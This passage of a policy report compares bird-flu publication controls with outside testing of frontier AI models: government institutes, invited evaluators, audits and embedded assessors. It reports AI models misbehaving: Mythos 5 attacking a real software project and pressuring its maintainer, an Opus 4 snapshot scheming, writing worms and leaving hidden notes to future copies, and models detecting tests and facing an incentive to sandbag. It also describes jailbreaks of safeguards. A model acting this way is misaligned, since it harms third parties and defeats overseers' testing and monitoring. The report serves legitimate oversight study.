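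Fouchier at first said he would send the revised manuscript to *Science* without an export licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). On 23 April the government held a closed meeting in The Hague with thirty experts, whom a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012) describes as specialists in health, science, security or arms control. Both lead researchers and representatives of the two journals attended. Fouchier then applied for the licence under protest, and Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for trade, granted it on 27 April. Bleker's reasons included the NSABB's new advice, which had no legal force in the United States.

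Erasmus still wanted a ruling that the government had no right to require a licence. EU rules exempt "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both. It found that the paper contained new details and that making the virus airborne was a practical goal. It added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work counted as basic.

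In mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled that judgment on procedural grounds. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no damage and had no case. The court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether he had needed a licence.

Researchers who comply and get permission therefore have no way to challenge the requirement afterwards. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), said the courts could take up the question again if the government refused a licence or a researcher declined to apply. He doubted that anyone would dare to publish without a licence. The health minister told parliament that the government considered its system intact (Ziengs and Schippers, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*,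 2015).

Enemark criticises the licensing rules because they only let officials forbid the export or allow full publication. He proposes a permit to send the complete findings to named recipients abroad, with copies to the governments that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. This might have provided the channel that the Americans lacked. Enemark admits that recipients could still pass the details on. The researchers would also lose a publication that might greatly advance their careers.

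| Question | US request | Dutch licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | HHS, on the board's advice | The Dutch government |
| What triggers action? | A judgement that publication would do more harm than good | The sending of listed technology outside the EU |
| What can the outsider ask? | Omission of details | A licence application, which the government may refuse |
| What follows a refusal? | No legal penalty | Up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine |
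| Who can review the decision? | No formal appeal; the board reconsidered after new data | The courts, but not once the researcher has a licence |

### Later rules on risky research

Reviewing a finished paper is a late and awkward way to control research, as officials in both countries said. In a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), the Dutch government called the export licence its only legal means of preventing publication and acknowledged that it came at the very end of a project. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed an independent committee to advise researchers earlier in a project. The government declined, saying that research institutions and the foreign ministry already had the expertise.

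The NSABB had proposed a system of earlier oversight in 2007 and was still waiting for an official response when the bird flu papers arrived. On 29 March 2012, as the board met again, the US government introduced a policy requiring agencies to routinely review the risks of research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House suspended new grants for experiments that gave certain viruses new properties, according to van der Bruggen's *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015).

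In December 2017, HHS replaced that pause with a review before funding. A panel of federal officials assesses whether a risky project's likely benefits justify the danger, and the funding agency then decides whether to fund it. Under this system, HHS approved new flu experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories but kept the panel's assessments confidential. The White House announced a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect in May 2025.

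US policy in 2026 is still based on Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on May 5, 2025. The order paused federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. The office missed that deadline. Agencies may bar violators from federal grants for up to five years, which is a heavy penalty for a university but matters little to a laboratory that takes no federal money.

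### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Outside reviewers of AI models face some of the NSABB's problems. They too may lack legal power and depend on the developer for much of their information. The specialists who best understand the risks may have a stake in the result. If the review happens just before launch, the developer has spent the money to build the model and wants to release it.

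A company can withdraw a hosted model after release, which is impossible with a published paper. The company can also limit a preview to chosen organisations, whereas NIH had no way to share the flu papers' methods so selectively. A request to hold back a hosted model is therefore easier to meet, and a mistaken approval is easier to correct. Open weights are much closer to a journal article, because the company cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

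NSABB members could read each manuscript in full, though they still disagreed about its dangers. AI evaluators also face a problem the board did not, because they cannot determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights. They have to test for them, and users may later find abilities that the tests missed. Approval before launch is therefore less conclusive for a model than for a paper, which makes being able to withdraw a hosted model more useful.

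The government also had more influence over the flu researchers than it has over most AI developers. Fouchier and Kawaoka relied on NIH funding and wanted a respected journal to publish their work. An AI company can raise private capital and release a model on its own servers, so officials can't influence the release by withholding a grant or persuading a journal editor.

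## Testing agreements with the American and British institutes

A government that wants to examine an unreleased AI model depends on the developer to provide it. The United States and Britain each have an institute that asks companies to share models voluntarily. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The British one, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

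Neither institute can stop a release under these agreements. They test models, tell the company and their own governments what they found, and may suggest fixes. The company decides whether to act on the findings and when to launch.

### Who has signed

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government had by then renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios quoted a spokesperson as saying the agreements "reflect updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) usually records what two parties intend to do without letting either sue to enforce it.

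CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some on models that were still unreleased. The total doesn't show how often CAISI tested a model early enough to influence its launch, because the agreements also cover testing after release.

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. The link went dead and later redirected to CAISI's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department did not immediately explain the removal, and The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* says it did not necessarily mean the end of the programme. But CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), so it has little protection if the administration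 loses interest.

The same article overlooks Meta when it counts every major American developer as a participant. In June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement, though it had launched its Muse Spark model in April. The administration was pressing it by email to submit its models for review, according to a New York Times report relayed by Reuters. A Meta spokesperson said the company was working through the details and expected to sign, Quartz (2026) reported. Meta also attended a White House meeting on 4 August about the government's new review framework, according to Fortune (2026), but attendance doesn't commit a company to submit a model.

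Britain's arrangement dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where several leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. UK AISI has since studied more than 30 systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Most of the companies whose cooperation it needs are American, so US policy could affect its access. In August 2026 it was still unclear whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with early access under the US framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

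### What the testers get, and what they report

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Someone who later finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, could then use that ability. Companies therefore often give CAISI a version with reduced or removed safeguards, so that it can measure what the model can do. To find out how well the safeguards work, a tester also needs the version that customers will get, with its filters switched on.

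Staff from other US agencies may join CAISI's evaluations, and some of the work can take place in classified environments. The evaluators regularly give feedback through a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST says the agreements are meant for sharing information, informing the government about AI capabilities and encouraging "voluntary product improvements".

The public learns much less. When the three companies signed in May, the administration did not disclose the detailed terms of the agreements. CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but the most accessible account of its findings on an American model may be the system card, a report that the developer issues with a new model. UK AISI publishes some results itself, including some on GPT-5.5.

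| Question | Answer under the testing agreements |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | CAISI or UK AISI, once the company gives access |
| What triggers action? | Usually an upcoming launch, though testing can continue afterwards |
| What can the outsider ask? | Access to the model, including versions with weaker safeguards, and changes to the product |
| What follows a refusal? | No legal penalty under the agreement, though officials may apply pressure, as they did with Meta |
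| Who can review the decision? | There is no binding decision to appeal; the company can reject a finding it thinks is wrong |

### GPT-5.5 and the unverified fix

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 after both institutes had tested it. Each received a version close to the one OpenAI planned to launch and another that refused requests less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes what they found.

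CAISI tested the model's abilities in biology and hacking. It saw no broad increase in biological capabilities of concern to national security over a version of the older GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to help with any request. In hacking, its specialists observed a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming. They used the launch version and switched to the less restricted version when the model refused. The card doesn't include scores for the biology or hacking tests.

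UK AISI's results are more specific and more worrying. On its hardest set of short hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 per cent within five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 points. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4 per cent, with a margin of 19.8 points. The ranges overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The institute also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 had never completed it. UK AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once someone had given it access. The model failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. The simulated networks also lacked many defences that a real network might have.

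OpenAI nevertheless planned to offer the model to the public, so its safeguards were important. The model refuses requests that would clearly enable an attack. A fast filter picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model checks the answers in them and blocks the most dangerous. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts, and security professionals can apply for a programme with fewer limits.

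UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past these protections for many forbidden requests. With it, the model gave prohibited answers to every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including during long tasks in which it used tools. Most people couldn't or wouldn't put in six hours of expert work, but someone who finds such a method can pass it on to people with no expertise.

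OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI was supposed to check the final safeguards but could not verify that they worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI launched the model without that verification.

There was some other evidence that the repairs had helped. OpenAI had hired or invited outside experts to attack the safeguards, and it reported that the final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had found and confirmed. That is a useful check against known attacks, but weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker could do after studying the new defences for another six hours, which is roughly what UK AISI would have tried to find out.

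Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust and that monitoring accounts gave some extra protection. It also noted that Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the general public at the time, although the two models appeared to have similar hacking abilities. UK AISI had access to both models but no power to impose either company's choice about who could use them.

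### What the findings have changed

In one documented case, an institute's finding led a company to change its safeguards before launching GPT-5.5. Anthropic has also fixed weaknesses found in its work with CAISI. According to SecureWorld, testers had got past its protections by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by replacing some characters in the text with others. Outside testers can find such tricks because they don't share the developer's assumptions about how people will attack.

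The testing may also have contributed to a wider improvement in safeguards. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. Companies have their own reasons to build better safeguards, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the institutes.

Launch dates that moved solely because of a test under these agreements are much harder to find. CAISI played a part in the government's 2026 decisions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but officials had other means of influence in those cases. A voluntary agreement gives a company a chance to fix a problem before customers encounter it. If the fix takes longer than expected, the company has to choose between delaying the release and launching despite the tester's remaining doubts.

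Access has also been uneven. Meta had no agreement when it released Muse Spark, and UK AISI's access to GPT-5.5 failed when it mattered most. Transformer reported that Anthropic limited Mythos to American organisations and UK AISI, which worried central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere. Within the US government, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, did not have it. Not all of these gaps come from companies refusing a tester, but they show how much discretion developers have over which public bodies can access their models.

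### Short tests of a moving target

A developer keeps working on a model while outsiders test it. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, examined two versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April, two weeks before the launch. Both differed slightly from the released model. Such small changes may not affect the results, but confirming that requires testing again, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final version. It also did not systematically test whether jailbreaks could defeat the biological safeguards.

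Test results also depend on how much computing the tester can use. UK AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 50 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a short hacking task, and to 100 million for each simulated network attack. The model's performance was still improving when it reached those limits. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could run it for longer, so the scores are better read as a minimum. OpenAI makes the same point about its evaluations in general, and adds that better prompts or more training could also bring out abilities that testers missed.

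Giving testers a model without its usual protections creates risks. In July 2026 UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, as was then its standard practice, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

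In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm but called it serious. The institute has since tightened its security and monitoring, and it no longer leaves internet access on by default. A company might hesitate to hand over an unrestricted model after such an incident, but these models should still be tested, because this run revealed a risk to anyone who lets Mythos 5 work unsupervised.

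In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to work out why the model had done it by recreating the exercise in simulation. They found that the model often decided, without good reason, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning suggests that it thought nothing was real.

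Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with an ordinary user. Testers could then approve a model without having seen how it normally behaves. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-5.5 for deception, found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test in 22.1 per cent of samples, up from 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4.

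In one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50 per cent on a set of questions, to see whether the model would hide its abilities. The model answered 99.6 per cent correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it was being tested, and sometimes it named the kind of test. This awareness disappeared when Apollo asked the questions without the incentive to do badly. The model may still behave the same way elsewhere, but its awareness of the test makes the high score weaker evidence of honesty.

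Developers see the same thing in their own tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found internal signs that the model recognised a test and let this influence what it did. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32 to 36 per cent. Cheema points out that knowing how often this happens isn't enough, because Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

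AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. If testers miss a problem before release, the company may therefore have more trouble noticing it once the model is in use.

### Advice as the price of access

A company that gives an institute its model with the safeguards removed is sharing one of its most sensitive products with people who may find serious faults in it, and it may be more willing to do so if the results cannot block its launch. If the institutes had a veto, the company's lawyers might get involved in every exchange, and its engineers might stop volunteering information the rules did not require. Testers would probably see models later and learn less about them.

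A veto would also change what the testers had to prove. An uncertain result can be useful as advice. UK AISI could tell OpenAI that its model had completed a network attack once in ten tries, and OpenAI could decide how to respond. An official who wanted to block the release on that evidence would have to explain why one success was too many, and the company would reasonably want a way to appeal. Diana Kelley, a security executive who spoke to SecureWorld, warned that government review should not become "a bottleneck or a checkbox exercise".

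One objection is that the company still judges its own model. OpenAI's framework defines how dangerous a model must be before extra protections apply, and an internal OpenAI group decided that GPT-5.5's protections were sufficient. UK AISI supplied some of the best evidence against those protections but had no say in what counted as an adequate fix. In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim called it laudable that companies let the institutes test their models, but argued that the testing is of limited use if the testers can't verify a model's safety and the company doesn't have to listen to them. He did not think any frontier developer should make the final decision.

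The argument from access also holds only if companies would reject stricter terms, and they have several reasons not to. Ronald Lewis, who works on cybersecurity governance at the software security firm Black Duck, told SecureWorld that taking part signals that a company is responsible and stimulates demand for security products. Companies that work with CAISI can influence what the government regards as safe AI. They may also want to stay on good terms with an administration that is willing to pressure companies that refuse. These incentives suggest that the institutes could ask for somewhat more without losing access.

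It also means that a company can benefit from a test with poor results. A customer who reads that two government institutes examined GPT-5.5 may assume that they approved it, even though one of them had broken the model's safeguards and could not check the repair. OpenAI's disclosure of this allowed critics to object, but it came on launch day, too late for publicity to delay the release.

OpenAI could have dealt with the GPT-5.5 problem by promising to give UK AISI a working copy of the final safeguards and a fixed number of days to attack them before launch. The delay would have been short, and OpenAI would still have made the decision, with better evidence. If the institute broke the safeguards again and the company considered the remaining risk acceptable, the promise would not settle the disagreement, and one of them would have to make the final decision.

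## Independent evaluators invited by the companies

Companies also invite private groups to examine their models. Two of the best known are Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and METR, a non-profit that studies what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are. UK AISI can at least tell ministers if it finds a fault that a company won't fix, but these private groups have little leverage beyond their reputation and the right to publish an opinion, which a contract may limit.

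### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot (a copy saved before training has finished) of Claude Opus 4, its next flagship model. Apollo tested whether the model would deceive people or sabotage their plans when that helped it reach a goal. Most of the tests opened with an instruction to pursue some goal "at all costs", which ordinary customers rarely write but someone with bad intentions might.

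Anthropic published the findings in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). The snapshot schemed far more readily than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up a lie when the testers asked follow-up questions. It tried to write self-spreading computer worms, invented legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

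Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the snapshot being too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Late in the process, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out a set of training examples in which the model refuses such instructions. Anthropic trained later versions either on those examples or in other ways meant to correct the same flaw. It released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

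Apollo had therefore advised against releasing a version that customers never received. The system card contains no formal results from Apollo's tests on the released version, so it is unknown whether Apollo would have approved it. Readers had to rely on Anthropic's own checks, as they later did on OpenAI's for GPT-5.5.

It's also hard to tell how much difference Apollo's advice made, since Anthropic's own testers had seen early versions follow harmful instructions too. Still, testing a model this early leaves the company time to retrain it.

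### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also judges whether a company's written case for safety is sound. Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how much danger its models pose. METR first examined one in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

In May 2026 METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also prepared a second review to cover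 changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026 and ran to 186 pages. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), asked whether the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

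Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. That makes the agreement less reassuring, because it might not hold for a more capable model. They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

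The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could tell readers this but could not show them the examples, so readers had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although outsiders cannot know whether its veto power made the reviewers more cautious in their first draft. The review could not have delayed the models it covered, because it appeared on 20 October, about three months after the date it assessed.

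In November METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which is supposed to alert it before the danger of AI speeding up AI research becomes serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed it, so METR's doubt had no automatic consequence.

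### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator needs employees who will explain how things work in practice, because documents show only what someone at the company chose to write down. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

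The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company objected to how it was done. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

If OpenAI's account is right, the dispute is about confidentiality. A company will share its secrets with an evaluator only if it can control who passes them on, and an evaluator that receives them through an unofficial channel may not be able to use them. If Korbak's account is right, someone whose work included talking to METR lost the job because of how they talked to METR. Colleagues would then have good reason to give METR only the official view, making it harder for METR to learn about problems that managers had overlooked or preferred not to discuss.

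The public evidence doesn't show which account is true. OpenAI's staff still have to decide what to tell an evaluator, and saying less is safest for them. Written rules on what employees may share, agreed before an assessment starts, would protect both sides better than a general promise of openness.

### What makes an evaluator independent

The most obvious concern is that an evaluator that depends on fees from the company it examines has a reason to please it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess and listed financial dependence as another concern. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work on Claude Mythos 5.1. An evaluator that refuses fees still has costs, so it needs donors, and its staff can take on only a limited number of reviews.

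METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside because of such ties. METR's published criticism suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, but readers can't tell whether it has held back other criticism. The bird flu board had a similar difficulty, because the people who understood the experiments best worked in the same field.

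A company that chooses what a reviewer examines can keep the reviewer away from the worst problems. When METR reviews a risk report, the company has already decided which dangers to discuss and what evidence to present. METR can point out gaps, as it did in May, but it may not know about a problem the report leaves out.

An evaluator also needs enough time and enough information. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It ran only a small number of its own tests and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. It called the result a preliminary assessment. The terms of three METR projects at Anthropic, all published within about two months, show how much the arrangements can vary:

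| Project | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final wording |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact it |
| Assessment of AI research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |

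Evaluators with deeper access see more confidential information, so the company has more to redact from their reports. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, and arguably a safety concern in itself, but the redactions mean that outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, needed much less redaction. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its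 conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the report.

Even an evaluator with a right to publish may want the company to invite it back. The company can therefore influence the evaluator without threatening it, because it can choose someone else next time. An evaluator that loses access also loses much of its ability to inform the public. Gyges considers this dependence decisive, because Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR has over it. Hiring several evaluators may help if they check each other's work, but it also makes each of them easier to replace.

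| Question | Answer for invited evaluators |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | A private group that the company has chosen |
| What triggers action? | An invitation, often before a launch or after the company has written a risk report |
| What can the outsider ask? | More evidence, changes to the model or a delay, all as advice |
| What follows a refusal? | At most a critical publication, if the terms allow one |
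| Who can review the decision? | There is nothing binding to appeal; the company can answer in public |

### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Readers often can't tell whether an outside evaluation was a two-week test or a thorough investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits that would make this clear. Auditors would use non-public information to check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally.

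The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches current best practice, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's word and assesses risks across the company. The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it in some important way, so readers of a level 2 report would still have to rely heavily on the company's honesty.

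The company and the auditor would first agree on the audit's scope and level. The auditor would then choose its own methods and change the scope if something unexpected came up. The company could correct factual errors before publication. Its board and executives would get the full report, and the public might get a shortened one. Each conclusion would come with conditions and would lapse when those no longer held, so nobody could present approval of an early snapshot as approval of a model the company had since retrained.

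To stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work at METR or Apollo, which could gain business from such a system, so it matters that the proposal also includes oversight of auditors.

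An audit of this kind would only provide information, but it could still delay a release if someone the company depends on refused to go ahead without it. For example, the proposal suggests that governments should require audits when they buy AI systems. A company that wanted a government contract might wait for the auditor to finish, but one that sold mainly to consumers could release its model anyway.

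Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is enough to audit yet. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. METR's difficulty with the August risk report supports this view. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, but a higher assurance level will not improve a poor measure of misalignment. Heavy redaction makes better measures harder to develop, because other researchers can't improve on evidence they never see.

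### Assessors inside the company

Evaluators who test a model from outside also learn little about how a company uses it internally. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had come to hack Hugging Face. The two groups could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

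Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe both projects and propose a more permanent arrangement. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The company and the evaluator agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection.
2. The evaluator gets the same access as employees who do similar safety work. If the company refuses a request, it has to explain why.
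3. The assessment runs continuously, with separate investigations after serious incidents or major changes.
4. The evaluator publishes a detailed report at least every quarter. The company may redact sensitive information, but it can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable.
5. A named senior employee takes responsibility for the company's response, and the company publishes a plan for the recommendations it accepts.
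6. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. In time, the worst of them should go to a government body if nothing else has worked.

The last step comes closest to letting a reviewer delay a release. The evaluator could not stop a launch itself, but it could bypass the managers who wanted to launch and take its objection to people who might have the power to stop it. Continuous access would also let it object before the release, which is impossible when a review arrives three months afterward.

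Companies have started to adopt parts of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. By 15 October, six METR employees had begun working at Anthropic with access similar to its staff's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require some redactions. Without a company veto, a reviewer with unwelcome findings is clearly better placed than under the terms of the misalignment review.

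Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges objects that METR lacks a regulator's authority, and the comparison is weak here because a bank can't send its supervisor away. Six people are also few for a company that constantly changes its models and internal systems. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to see problems the way the staff do. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods between jobs mainly to protect trade secrets, but these might also reduce that risk, since evaluators would be less tempted to treat the work as a route to a job at the company.

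### Reviews against the company's own promises

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will recognise and respond to dangerous capabilities. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an outside party check whether a company follows its framework. The reviewer looks for evidence that the company kept each promise in the framework and reports where it did not. This is a narrower question than whether a model is safe, and in some ways an easier one, because a missing test or a skipped approval is much easier to establish than a hidden tendency in a model.

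A compliance review depends on promises specific enough for a reviewer to tell whether the company has kept them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. A company could fully comply with such a framework and still release a model that its own testers considered dangerous. Compliance reviews may also encourage vagueness, because a company can reduce its risk of failing one by promising less.

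A compliance review can only provide information unless the company's framework makes the release depend on something the reviewer can check. If OpenAI's framework had made the launch of GPT-5.5 depend on UK AISI's final check, a reviewer could have reported before the launch that this condition was not met, and OpenAI would have had to wait or openly break its commitment. Breaking it could also have led to a fine, since California's frontier AI law allows up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and $1 million is a small sum for a frontier developer in a hurry to launch.

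## Boards and agreements that carry a power to halt

The evaluators that companies invite can only advise, but a few other bodies have the right to stop a release because a company promised it to a business partner or a state official. These bodies are close to the companies they check, and the public rarely sees how they use their authority.

### The board Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and uses its models in products such as Bing. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine powerful models before launch. In safety policies published in October 2023, Microsoft said that the board reviewed models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release or a later deployment, and that it had reviewed GPT-4. If the board worked as described, managers at either company needed the agreement of people who did not report to them before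 deploying such a model.

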